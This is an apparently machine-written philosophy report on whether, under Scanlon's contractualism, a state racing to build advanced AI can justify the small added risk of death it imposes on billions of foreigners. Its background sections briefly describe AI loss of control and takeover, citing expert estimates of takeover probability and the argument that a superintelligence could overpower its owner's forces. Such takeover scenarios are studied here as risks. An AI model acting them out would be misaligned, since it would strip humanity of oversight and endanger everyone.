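# Contractualist objections to small risks imposed on billions of foreigners by a national AI race

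## Contractualism and the question it asks about a national AI race

Contractualism is the moral theory that the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Its central idea is that people should act in ways they could justify to each person their actions affect. An act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Philosophers have applied the theory to promises and rescues, and more recently to policies that expose large numbers of people to a small risk of death.

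A national race to build advanced artificial intelligence may be a policy of that kind. Suppose a state hurries to build such systems before its rivals do, and its haste slightly raises the chance of a worldwide catastrophe. Most of the people it endangers live outside its borders. One of them might be a farmer in Malawi, who has no vote in the racing state and no share in its gains. She can ask its government to justify this risk to her. For a contractualist, whether the race is permissible depends on whether the government has a good answer for her and for every other person individually. Pointing to the world's overall gain would not be a good answer, because the government must justify the risk to her in particular.

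Little published philosophy addresses this question directly. Most work on contractualism and AI is about how AI systems should reason, as in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) and *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025). Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism Then AMF* comes closer, since it compares preventing existential catastrophe with preventing malaria on contractualist grounds, but it is about where charitable money should go. So one mostly has to borrow arguments that philosophers devised for vaccines, shipwrecks and air traffic, and see how well they apply to an AI race.

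They do not always fit. The example closest to the farmer is probably Jeb, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* adapts from earlier work by Rahul Kumar and Elizabeth Ashford. Jeb is an Amish farmer who wants nothing to do with modern life but lives under a flight path, and he is killed by debris falling from an aeroplane. Like the farmer in Malawi, he bore a risk from which he expected no benefit. But the debris kills only Jeb, whereas the catastrophe that people fear from AI would kill his neighbours too.

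### The race and the feared catastrophe

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence would far surpass them. Here, a state races when it puts being first ahead of reducing the risks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) include this priority in their account of racing in *Against racing to AGI*. American officials have said openly that they want to win. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also cite more recent statements: the Trump administration's resolve to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers", the president's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and an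 August 2026 essay in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". They doubt that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the race is largely a choice by the United States, which has more freedom not to race than the word "race" implies.

Rendall and his co-authors see three dangers in a national AI race. A rival may win. The race may cause a war, for instance by tempting nuclear powers to automate the decision to launch, or by making each side fear that the other is about to gain a permanent lead. And people may lose control of systems far more intelligent than they are, which could end in human extinction. The farmer may have only a modest stake in which superpower comes first, but a nuclear war or a loss of control could kill her. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum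 reserve the word "catastrophic" for events that would kill at least 100 million people or be comparably bad. Some of the people running AI laboratories share the fear of catastrophe. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and Elon Musk of xAI has indicated that he takes part because he thinks it would happen even without him. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, includes both remarks. People disagree widely about how probable any of these dangers is.

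The farmer cannot blame the racing state for all of that probability, because some danger from AI would remain even if every state went slowly. She can complain only of the *added risk*, meaning the rise in the probability of worldwide catastrophe that comes from racing rather than from a stated alternative. This report calls that alternative *restraint*, which could mean that states develop AI more slowly, that several of them jointly limit its development, or that they suspend it altogether. These policies are quite different, so the added risk depends on which one is chosen for comparison.

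In a simplified case, a state of 340 million people races. The 8 billion foreigners outside it, including the farmer, each have 40 years left to live. Compared with restraint, racing raises each foreigner's risk of death by 1 in a million on the most optimistic assumption, 1 in 10,000 on a less optimistic one and 1 in 100 on the worst. Each citizen of the racing state gains the equivalent of 5 hours of life, after subtracting the citizen's own risk, and the foreigners get none of that gain. Real benefits would be spread less evenly, and real foreigners are not all equally exposed. But measuring both sides in time alive lets us compare one person's loss with another's gain, and using three levels of risk lets us see which verdicts depend on the size of the danger.

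### Scanlon's test

In Scanlon's formula, an act is wrong if it conflicts with any set of rules for people's conduct that "no one could reasonably reject" as the basis of an agreement that everybody makes freely and with knowledge of the facts. The test is whether the farmer *could* reasonably reject a principle, not whether she has actually agreed to it. Her complaint is therefore as strong if she has never heard of AI as it would be if she protested regularly. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) partly regrets having called the view "contractualism", because the name suggests an actual or imagined bargain, when what counts is the reasons people have for accepting or rejecting a principle.

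She accepts or rejects a principle, which is more general than one government's decision. For Scanlon, a principle is a claim that certain considerations are sufficient reason for anyone to act in a certain way under certain conditions. A principle permitting the race might be that a state may add to the risk of worldwide catastrophe whenever its citizens stand to benefit from its being first. It would permit any state in that position to add to the risk, now or in the future.

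Scanlon has two main reasons for working at this level. The first is that effects too small to notice can add up for the same person. In an example he takes from Derek Parfit, one act of pollution may shorten each victim's life by less than a minute, but many such acts may shorten it a great deal. The second is that people want assurance. Someone with reason to want privacy wants to be able to count on others not looking through her window, even if nobody happens to look tonight. Similarly, even if this particular race leaves the farmer unharmed, she has reason to want governments to accept that they may not risk her life whenever they think the odds are good.

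The farmer objects on behalf of anyone who might be in her position. Martin calls the relevant reasons generic, meaning that people plausibly have them because of their situation. The encyclopedia gives the example of a city that must dig up hazardous waste and warns its residents to stay indoors. One resident is so contrary that the warning tempts her to climb over the barrier. Secrecy would have kept her safer, but that does not entitle her to reject a policy of giving warnings, because people in general have good reason to want them. Similarly, a foreigner with a special horror of machines and a foreigner who finds the race thrilling have complaints exactly as strong as the farmer's. In the running case, all 8 billion people are in the same position. Outside that case, one would have to distinguish at least the old from the young, and those who will share in the benefits from those who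 will not.

Whether the farmer can reasonably reject a principle permitting the race depends on both her own burden and what the alternatives would do to other people. If every other available principle would impose a greater burden on someone else, a reasonable person in her place withdraws the objection. The strength of her *complaint*, as contractualists use the word, therefore depends on how much she stands to lose compared with an alternative. The choice of alternative can change that loss a good deal. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, discusses children who will die if doctors choose one vaccine, but who would have survived with a paralysed leg had the doctors chosen another. Such a child loses life with a paralysed leg, which is a somewhat smaller loss than life in full health.

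This gives a state in the race an obvious defence. If somebody else would race just as recklessly in its place, then its racing adds little to the farmer's risk and she has little to complain of. Musk's reported reason for taking part has this form. The defence is serious but incomplete. Scanlon discusses harms, such as pollution, that many agents cause together and that no norm yet restrains. He thinks that each agent in such cases must make some effort to get a norm established, for example by announcing a willingness to comply with it, as well as quietly doing the right thing. He is writing about individuals, and states may have more to lose from such announcements. But if his point carries over, the farmer could reject a principle that let a state race on the ground that others would race anyway, when it had never tried to find out whether they would agree to stop.

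The state's voters cannot defeat the Malawian farmer's complaint by not caring about it. In Scanlon's version of contractualism, each party has to weigh the others' reasons along with its own, and similar reasons have the same importance whoever has them. A citizen with no interest in Malawi must therefore still weigh the farmer's reason for wanting to stay alive. Gerald Gaus holds instead that a moral rule must be one that each person has reason, by their own standards, to prefer to having no rule. Scanlon rejects this view because it would let a single person who thinks certain others undeserving block a duty to help them. Whether a government may nevertheless favour the people who elected it is a harder question.

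Last, only personal reasons count. Parfit named two limits that Scanlon had placed on admissible complaints. The individualist restriction excludes complaints made on behalf of groups, and the impersonalist restriction excludes appeals to the goodness or badness of an outcome apart from its effect on particular people. The state therefore cannot defend the race by citing the sum of its citizens' gains or the glory of the scientific achievement. The farmer has to rest her case on her own 40 years, and cannot object that extinction would be a cosmic tragedy or would cut off a thousand generations. People who never come to exist have no complaint of their own, and she cannot make one for them. Scanlon does not deny that these things matter. He offers his theory as an account of what people owe to one another and leaves room for other values outside it.

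Personal reasons can also include objections to how a burden reaches someone, and the farmer may have one. The encyclopedia compares a rule that distributes burdens by race with one that distributes the same burdens at random. A person who does badly under either rule loses the same amount of well-being, but she has a further objection to the racist rule because it treats her as someone who counts for less. If the racing state left foreigners out of its deliberations altogether, the farmer has a similar objection, which does not obviously weaken as the risk shrinks.

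### Jones and the eight billion

The restriction to individual complaints matters most when many people want something small and one person needs something large. In Scanlon's example, known as Transmitter Room, Jones works at a television station, where electrical equipment has fallen on his arm. His hand is mashed and he is receiving extremely painful shocks. To free him, his rescuers would have to switch off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that a great many people are watching. The match has an hour left, and Jones's injury will not get worse in that time. Should his rescuers wait until the match ends?

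Scanlon thinks they should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. His reason rests on *pairwise comparison*, which compares Jones's complaint against waiting with each viewer's complaint against the interruption, one viewer at a time. Jones's hour of agony outweighs each viewer's fifteen minutes of missed football. Scanlon does not allow us to *aggregate*, that is, to add the viewers' complaints together until the total exceeds Jones's. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total well-being they produce, has to allow that with enough viewers Jones should go on suffering.

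Contractualists refuse to add up different people's benefits and burdens because of what John Rawls called the separateness of persons. It makes sense to endure an hour at the dentist for a year without toothache, because the same person experiences both. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) explains the standard charge against utilitarians, which is that they treat everyone's benefits and burdens as though they belonged to a single entity. Each viewer of the match has only fifteen minutes of football at stake, however many others are watching. Nobody enjoys the sum of the viewers' pleasures, and those pleasures don't compensate Jones for what he goes through.

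Bertram (2006), in the blog post *Philosophers and the World Cup*, jokingly doubted that the verdict in Transmitter Room matches common moral conviction. One reader replied more seriously that rescuing Jones spares him a harm while the viewers only miss out on a benefit, and that this could explain much of the intuition. If the verdict depends on the priority of preventing harm over providing benefits, the example gives no reason against adding up many small *harms*, and each foreigner may claim to suffer a small harm from the race. Rüger's Death versus Headaches avoids this problem because it involves harm on both sides. One can either save Ann from a terminal illness or spare any number of other people a mild headache, and most people still think Ann should be saved, however many headaches could be prevented instead. Some limit on adding up harms therefore seems to remain, at least where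 the smaller complaints are trivial beside the larger one.

Scanlon now calls it a mistake to have ruled out all adding of different people's complaints. He still thinks the viewers should lose, but because their enjoyment is irrelevant to whether one may leave a man in great pain. The strict ban on adding complaints remains the right place to begin, because it is the hardest version for the farmer to meet.

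Pairwise comparison, the rule that protects Jones, seems to leave the farmer without a strong complaint. Many contractualists reduce a complaint in proportion to how unlikely the harm is, which is called *discounting*. Steuwer observes that a 1 in 40 million chance of death is comparable to the risks people take when they cross the road, cook with gas or swim in the sea, so a complaint against having to bear it is rather trivial. At 1 in a million, the farmer's complaint begins to look trivial too. She would like to reply that 8 billion people bear the same risk, but under pairwise comparison their complaints can't be added to hers, just as a second million viewers' complaints can't be added to those of the first million. The government could tell each foreigner, perhaps truthfully, that their complaint was slight, and then proceed with a policy that might kill them all.

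The bar on adding up complaints also weakens the state's position, because the state may not multiply 5 hours by 340 million when it answers the farmer. It must compare one foreigner, who bears the added risk if the state races, with one citizen, who forgoes 5 hours if it does not. The farmer has a small chance of losing everything, whereas a football fan can lose at most a quarter of an hour of a match, and this difference may matter a great deal. Contractualists disagree about whether to measure her complaint by her prospects beforehand or by the harm she would suffer if the catastrophe came, and whether her complaint is small depends on which is right. If they should go by her prospects, the size of the added risk is very important. At 1 in 100, her complaint may be strong enough without counting those of other foreigners.

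## How large the added risk to one foreigner is

As a formula, the farmer's added risk of dying in a worldwide catastrophe is:

added risk = P(death | race) − P(death | alternative)

Most published figures estimate something like a foreigner's risk of death if the state races, but her complaint depends just as much on her risk under the alternative. Suppose racing carried a 10% chance of killing her. It would add 10 percentage points to her risk if the alternative were safe, 1 point if the alternative carried a 9% risk, and nothing if the alternative also carried a 10% risk.

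She might also survive the catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's threshold of 100 million deaths is about 1 person in 83. If she were no more exposed than anyone else, a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of a catastrophe of that size would raise her risk of death by about 1 in 8,000. In the running case the catastrophe kills everyone, so its probability is the same as her probability of dying in it. In real estimates the two differ, because forecasters define "catastrophe" in very different ways.

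### Choosing the alternative

Comparing the race with a world that never builds advanced AI tends to give a large added risk, because every danger from AI then counts. The dangers that AI would prevent have to be subtracted from that total. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from AI on the grounds that much else threatens humanity and AI might save people from it. If AI would prevent a pandemic that was going to kill the farmer, the race adds less to the farmer's overall risk. This reduction is smaller if restraint only delays AI, since a slower state would have the same technology to use against pandemics some years later.

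A state might instead slow down by itself. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind. Each month brings some chance of a catastrophic loss of control. That chance rises as the systems become more capable and improve faster, and it falls as safety research accumulates. The overall chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race at full speed, 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues safety research, and 27% if both pause for 12 months. Racing therefore adds 51 percentage points of risk compared with the leader pausing alone.

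Surprisingly, the rival's cooperation lowers the risk by only 2 points here, because the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader and so needs a full year to catch up with a leader that has stopped. An agreement mainly allows a longer pause. A leader that pauses alone would lose its lead after 12 months, whereas two countries that pause together can wait 24 months, which reduces the risk to 7%, or 36 months, which reduces it to 2.3%. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that the group recommends but does not predict, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

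None of these percentages is an estimate. Gan takes the starting point, a 75% chance of catastrophe when one country develops AI at full speed, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The model also assumes that the danger ends everywhere once the first country has finished, perhaps because that country can then protect the others. If the follower must still complete its own dangerous development, the 24-month joint pause leaves the risk at 79% instead of 7%. Even so, the model shows how much the added risk can change when only the alternative changes.

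The state will prefer to compare its race with an alternative that is nearly as dangerous, while the farmer will prefer to compare it with a safe one. Contractualism does not require them to agree on one comparison, so the farmer may point to any available alternative that would burden nobody as much as the race burdens her. Her objection then depends largely on whether such an alternative is available, and an agreement is available only if the rival would join it and keep to it.

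### If a rival would race anyway

Defenders of racing say that restraint only gives a rival the lead. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives a numerical example of how a government might reason. The United States is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead and then either lose control of it or dominate. A government that regards foreign domination as no better than extinction would go ahead, because 10% is the smaller risk.

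The calculation is different for the farmer because Chinese domination would not kill her. Suppose that China and the United States each have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build. If the United States holds back and China has a 20% chance of building one, her risk is 2%, and racing adds 8 percentage points. For racing to leave her no worse off, China's chance of losing control would have to be at least 50%. Even if China were certain to build superintelligence, it would have to be at least as likely as the United States to lose control for racing to add no risk. Defending the race therefore requires showing that the rival is dangerous as well as determined to race. Two countries racing each other may well be more dangerous than one developing AI without pressure.

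The risk that racing adds can also be negative. Gan tests two rules that a leader might impose on its own laboratories while the follower races. One caps the monthly risk, and the other makes researchers use AI models that are some months old. The leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 75% to 65% with the cap and to 68% with the older models, but the chance of a catastrophe anywhere rises from 80% to 97% and 87% respectively. Both rules slow the leader late in development, when the systems are most dangerous, so the follower catches up and two countries run dangerous systems at once. Racing would reduce the farmer's risk by 17 points compared with the cap and 7 compared with the older models, so she would have no complaint about the risk. Compared with a 12-month pause, racing adds 51 points. Whether restraint raises or lowers her risk therefore depends on the policy, even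 against the same rival.

Katzke and Futerman grant the defence its two assumptions, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are well informed and care above all about survival. They argue that, on those assumptions, racing is extremely dangerous for the state that does it. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to be at another country's mercy would have reason to attack its data centres before the project was complete. Secrecy would not help much, because a rival that could spy on the project could steal the research and keep up, and one that could not would have more reason to use force. Loss of control would also be worse and more likely. A system able to overpower every army could overpower its owner's, and an advantage that large would probably require progress too sudden for methods of control to keep pace. Finally, whoever controlled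 the system would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, which would threaten the liberal democracy the race is meant to defend.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers joint restraint to every other outcome and races only if it expects the other to. Imperfect verification can then be enough, because neither side wants to cheat. Restraint by one state may also change what its rival does. If Rendall and his co-authors are right that China is not yet determined to race, an American decision to race could turn China into the determined rival that was supposed to justify racing.

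This argument is strong against anyone who holds both assumptions. Someone who expects a large but not decisive advantage can reject it, and may think winning is worth some risk. Gan's game has that structure. A secret advance is worth 3.2 to the country that gets away with it, joint restraint 2.5, an open race 1.0, and waiting while the rival advances 0.6. With these payoffs an agreement needs monitoring, though at the start a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), on using specialised chips to enforce agreements, reaches a similarly hopeful result.

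With a 10% chance of catastrophe and a limited premium on victory, breaking the agreement would make sense for a state only if its odds of winning were at least about 3 to 1.

A leader that feared catastrophe enough would not race, even if its rival did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) distinguishes four situations by how much each side fears catastrophe and how much it fears losing. In one, both sides race because each fears being overtaken more than it fears catastrophe. In another, the leader does best to pause while the laggard races on. Gan puts the scenario's own 80% risk into the game and finds something similar. When the rival breaks the agreement, the leader at first does better to keep waiting than to race too. A government that believes the danger is that great can hardly tell the farmer that its rival leaves it no choice.

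### What experts have estimated

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked thousands of AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad. According to the group's *FAQ*, the question was worded in four ways, and the median answer was 5% for three of the wordings and 10% for the fourth. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites higher estimates from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%, and from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who said 20% in 2023. Neither was estimating the chance that any given person dies.

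The most detailed recent survey is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025, its 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. Between rounds, they could read one another's anonymous reasons and revise their answers. The experts estimated a 21.5% chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carry on as they are. But a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, so some catastrophes would kill nobody. A million deaths is about 1 in 8,000 of the world's people, so a ten-percentage-point rise in the chance of an event that killed exactly a million people would add only about 1 in 80,000 to the farmer's risk of dying.

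Experts also disagree enormously. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to have 22 people with opposed views debate the risk. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly people with a record of accurate forecasting, put it at 0.12%. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, based on thousands of hand-coded answers, reports that most researchers do not talk about extinction when they describe their worries in their own words. That is some reason to doubt that fear of extinction is widespread in the field. It is weaker evidence about how likely researchers think extinction is, because someone can think it 5% likely and still mention disinformation first.

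All these figures are for total risk, and the farmer needs the part that comes from racing. That part can't be calculated as a fraction of the total, because the respondents have already allowed for the possibility that states will cooperate, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out. Suppose a researcher thinks cooperation and a race are equally likely, and puts the risk at 1% with cooperation and 9% with a race. She will tell the survey 5%, but by her own estimates racing adds 8 points, which is more than the total she reported.

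No survey seems to have asked experts to estimate the risk both with and without a national race. The closest is by Saeri and colleagues, whose 24 risks include "competitive dynamics", meaning that companies or states in a race release unsafe systems. Experts gave this a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With pragmatic safety measures, the estimate fell to between 5% and 10%, a drop of roughly 7 to 12 percentage points. But those measures are not the same as giving up the race, and these estimates also use the low threshold for a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses a threshold nearer to the farmer's concern, the death of more than 10% of the world's population, but its scenarios differ in how AI progresses, not in whether states race.

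Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the chance of an AI takeover under several levels of political will, including 7% with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and 75% with almost no dedicated effort. The 68-point difference is the nearest thing to a direct estimate of how much restraint would reduce the risk, but it is one person's judgement and combines the effect of racing with the effect of neglecting safety. A takeover also need not kill everyone.

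In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) isolates the effect of competition more cleanly, though between companies rather than countries. In the model, three competing laboratories get through the dangerous period in 18 months. A common rule on how much computing power they devote to research would lengthen that period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 6%. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, and it does not slow the race in the model. The 75% is again an input, so the difference of 69 percentage points measures what competition would do in a scenario that was already very dangerous.

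If racing accounts for a fifth of a total risk of 5%, it adds a risk of 1 in 100. If it accounts for a tenth of the sceptics' 0.12%, it adds about 1 in 8,000. For the added risk to be 1 in a million, the most optimistic of the three levels in the running case, racing would have to account for less than a thousandth of the sceptics' total. That level is therefore hard to defend by doubting that AI is dangerous, unless one doubts it far more than those sceptics did. It is easier to defend by arguing that restraint would achieve almost nothing, which is the argument about the rival again.

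### What the risk costs one person

Forty years is about 21 million minutes. A 1-in-a-million risk of losing them therefore shortens the farmer's life expectancy by 21 minutes. The same multiplication gives the other levels:

| Added risk to each foreigner | Life expectancy each loses | Expected foreign deaths | Share of a 5% total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 21 minutes | 8,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
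| 1 in 10,000 | 35 hours | 800,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 1 in 100 | 146 days | 80 million | 1 in 5 |

A citizen's gain of 5 hours is about fourteen times the first loss and a seventh of the second. The loss equals the gain when the added risk is about 1 in 70,000.

The second and third columns show averages, and no foreigner will actually die 21 minutes early. At a risk of 1 in a million, there are 999,999 chances that the race kills no one and one chance that it kills all 8 billion people. Häggström makes the same calculation for the release of a single AI model and calls 8,000 expected deaths "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He is wary of resting the case on this calculation because decision theorists have long argued about whether to multiply a very small probability by a very large loss. Contractualists also question whether a total of expected deaths should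 count at all if each person's complaint must be considered separately.

### The atomic test and the collider

Governments and scientists have twice had to ask what chance of destroying the world would be small enough. Before the first atomic test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later told the novelist Pearl Buck what limit he had set, in an interview she published in 1959. Kent (2000) recounts in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had proved greater than 3 in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower.

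With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, Compton's reported limit of 3 in a million comes to some 7,000 expected deaths. For someone with 40 years left, a risk of that size shortens life expectancy by about an hour. The limit is three times the lowest level in the running case and about a thirtieth of the middle one, and Compton set it during a war against Nazi Germany. In the same interview, which Katzke and Futerman quote, he said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The government in their example, by contrast, considers domination by a rival as bad as extinction.

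Compton's figure is probably of little use as an estimate of the actual risk. Kent could not see how any calculation had produced it, since the physicists' report argued strongly that ignition was impossible in practice and gave no probability. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe about it through an intermediary. Bethe, who had been central to the original work, thought Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". But Compton never corrected the interview, so he presumably did regard a risk of about that size as the most he could accept. The precedent shows what one powerful official thought tolerable, but not whether the people at risk had reason to tolerate it.

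The second case is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, or RHIC, at Brookhaven in New York. Around 1999 some people feared that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would turn the Earth into strange matter. Physicists had good theoretical grounds for thinking this impossible, and they also had evidence from cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions in space. If those collisions produced killer strangelets, stars would explode more often than astronomers observe. One group inferred from this that ten years of experiments carried a risk below 2 in 100 million, and called the bound "safe and stringent".

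Kent multiplied the 2-in-100-million chance of killing everyone by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 deaths. He argued that nobody would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. If a catastrophe is at least as bad as the same number of separate deaths, as is usually assumed, then that chance is no better than the certainty of 120 deaths. The leader of a panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, thought it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

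Kent used British rules on radioactive waste to work out what limit would be consistent with existing policy. The regulator wanted the people most exposed to a disposal site to face a risk of serious harm below 1 in a million a year. An accident there would typically kill about 5 people. The world's population is roughly a billion times larger, so if the acceptable probability must fall at least as fast as the number of deaths rises, the limit for killing everyone is at most a billionth of 1 in a million, or 10^-15 a year. Kent added that counting future generations would lower the limit to about 10^-22, but the farmer cannot use that argument, because people who never exist have no complaint.

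One objection is that this leaves out the benefits. Kent accepts that a sufficiently valuable experiment might justify a risk above 10^-15, but argues that its supporters should then say the risk is worth taking and stop calling it negligible. Others suggested that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than natural ones, such as the risk of extinction from a large asteroid strike, which might be 10^-8 to 10^-9 a year. Kent replies that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year would get little sympathy for pointing out that far more die of natural causes. A foreigner could give the same reply to a racing government that points to pandemics and nuclear war, unless the race would actually protect her from them.

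The collider figure is an upper bound, while every AI figure above is an estimate. The physicists showed that the risk was at most 2 in 100 million if their assumptions held, and it may well have been zero. Kent thinks one should still ask whether one would go ahead if the risk were as high as the bound allows. The position is worse with AI because nobody has a comparable bound. Cosmic rays have been causing collisions like the collider's for billions of years, but there is no similar natural record for a race to superintelligence. A researcher's figure of 5% is a guess at the risk itself, and it could be too low as easily as too high.

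A strict contractualist may also reject a step in Kent's derivation of his limit. The British rule limits the risk to each person near the waste site to 1 in a million a year, and Kent makes this a billion times stricter solely because of the number of people a global catastrophe would kill. Without that factor, the farmer gets the same protection as someone living near the waste site, and the most optimistic estimate of the risk from the race equals the limit for one year.

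## Objections based on each person's prospects beforehand (ex ante contractualism)

Ex ante contractualists measure the farmer's complaint by her prospects when the government decides. They discount each harm the policy might do her by its probability, then subtract her expected gains. At a risk of 1 in a million, her expected loss is therefore 21 minutes of life, even if the catastrophe later kills her. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends this method, using a choice between vaccines as its main example.

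In Mass Vaccination, a virus will kill a million young children unless the authorities act, and they can produce only one of three vaccines. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, and each child's outcome is independent of the others'. Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children but does nothing for the other 1,000 because of their genes. The authorities know which children these are.

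With Vaccine 1, no child dies, but every child is certain to be paralysed in one leg for life. With Vaccine 2, each child has a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, and about 1,000 will die. With Vaccine 3, exactly 1,000 identifiable children are certain to die. Frick ranks Vaccine 2 first, Vaccine 1 second and Vaccine 3 last, because a one-in-a-thousand risk of death gives a child a weaker complaint than a certain lifelong disability, and certain death gives the strongest complaint. As Rüger reports the distinction, Vaccine 2 is a case where "we know that someone will die", and Vaccine 3 is one where "there is someone whom we know will die".

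Frick argues for this ranking by first supposing that one child, Ann, is the only patient, and that the doctors must choose between Vaccines 1 and 2 solely for her good. If full health is worth 10, death 0, and life with a paralysed leg 8, Vaccine 1 gives her 8 for certain and Vaccine 2 gives her an expected 9.99. More generally, Vaccine 2 is better for her as long as the paralysis would make her life worse by more than a thousandth. Adding the other 999,999 children doesn't change Ann's prospects, and theirs are the same as hers, so Vaccine 2 is better for each child. If a child dies, the doctors can tell the parents that they did what was in that child's interest when they had to choose. They could not say this to any of the parents if they had used Vaccine 1.

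The general rule is the ex ante Pareto principle, which requires choosing an option if it gives every person higher expected well-being than any other option does. Rüger rejects the principle but finds the argument for it "very seductive".

The argument works equally well if the children's fates are tied together. A vaccine with a 0.1% chance of killing all one million children would offer Ann the same prospect as Vaccine 2, and her doctors would have the same reason to choose it. Many people would hesitate to use such a vaccine, and an AI race imposes this kind of risk.

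### Scanlon's change of mind

In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon measured complaints by outcomes. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, explains that Scanlon had in mind rules such as one that lets the authorities choose a few people at random and force them to undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments. Before the draw, nearly everyone has better prospects with this rule than without it, because they will probably benefit from the discoveries and probably won't be chosen. If only prospects mattered, nobody could reasonably reject the rule, yet hardly anyone thinks such experiments are permissible.

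Scanlon later moved part of the way towards Frick's position, and credited an early version of Frick's article. Scanlon (2013), in *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska*, argues that the risk of harm should "sometimes" count ex ante. On this view, one can judge vaccines by people's prospects and still condemn the forced experiments.

The race is harder to defend than the experiments in one respect, because the farmer runs the risk for someone else's benefit, while people at risk under the experimental rule will probably get the medicine themselves. It is easier to defend in another, because the experimenters use their victims as a means to knowledge, while the racing state does not need the farmer for its aims and would prefer that she survive.

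In *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, James (2012) presents imposing risks for social benefit as a dilemma for contractualists. Those who allow objections based on actual outcomes can hardly justify the risks that most public policy creates. Those who consider only expected outcomes have to explain how their advice differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which adds up everybody's gains and losses.

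In Mass Vaccination, ex ante contractualism hardly differs from cost-benefit analysis, since an option that is best for each child also has the best total. The two views disagree about the race, but not in the farmer's favour. At an added risk of 1 in a million, a cost-benefit analyst would reject the race because foreigners' expected loss of 2.8 billion hours exceeds citizens' gain of 1.7 billion hours. An ex ante contractualist who refuses to add across people would allow it, because each foreigner's expected loss is 21 minutes and each citizen's gain is 5 hours.

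### When interests conflict from the start

The single-person argument can't justify the race in the running example, because racing is not in everyone's interest beforehand. A guardian who cared only about the farmer would choose restraint, while one who cared only about a citizen would choose the race. Rüger, following Frick, calls such cases "competitive ex ante". The ex ante Pareto principle does not apply to them, so the contractualist must instead compare the strongest complaint on each side.

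Rethink Priorities illustrates the comparison with Amy, who has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and two hundred other people, who each have a 1% chance. You can remove Amy's risk or everyone else's, but not both. Helping the two hundred would prevent two expected deaths, while helping Amy would prevent 0.5. An ex ante contractualist probably has to help Amy, because she stands to gain fifty times as much as any of the others. Frick reasons similarly about a trapped miner and his colleagues' future safety, although he thinks other moral considerations should take precedence when enough lives are at stake.

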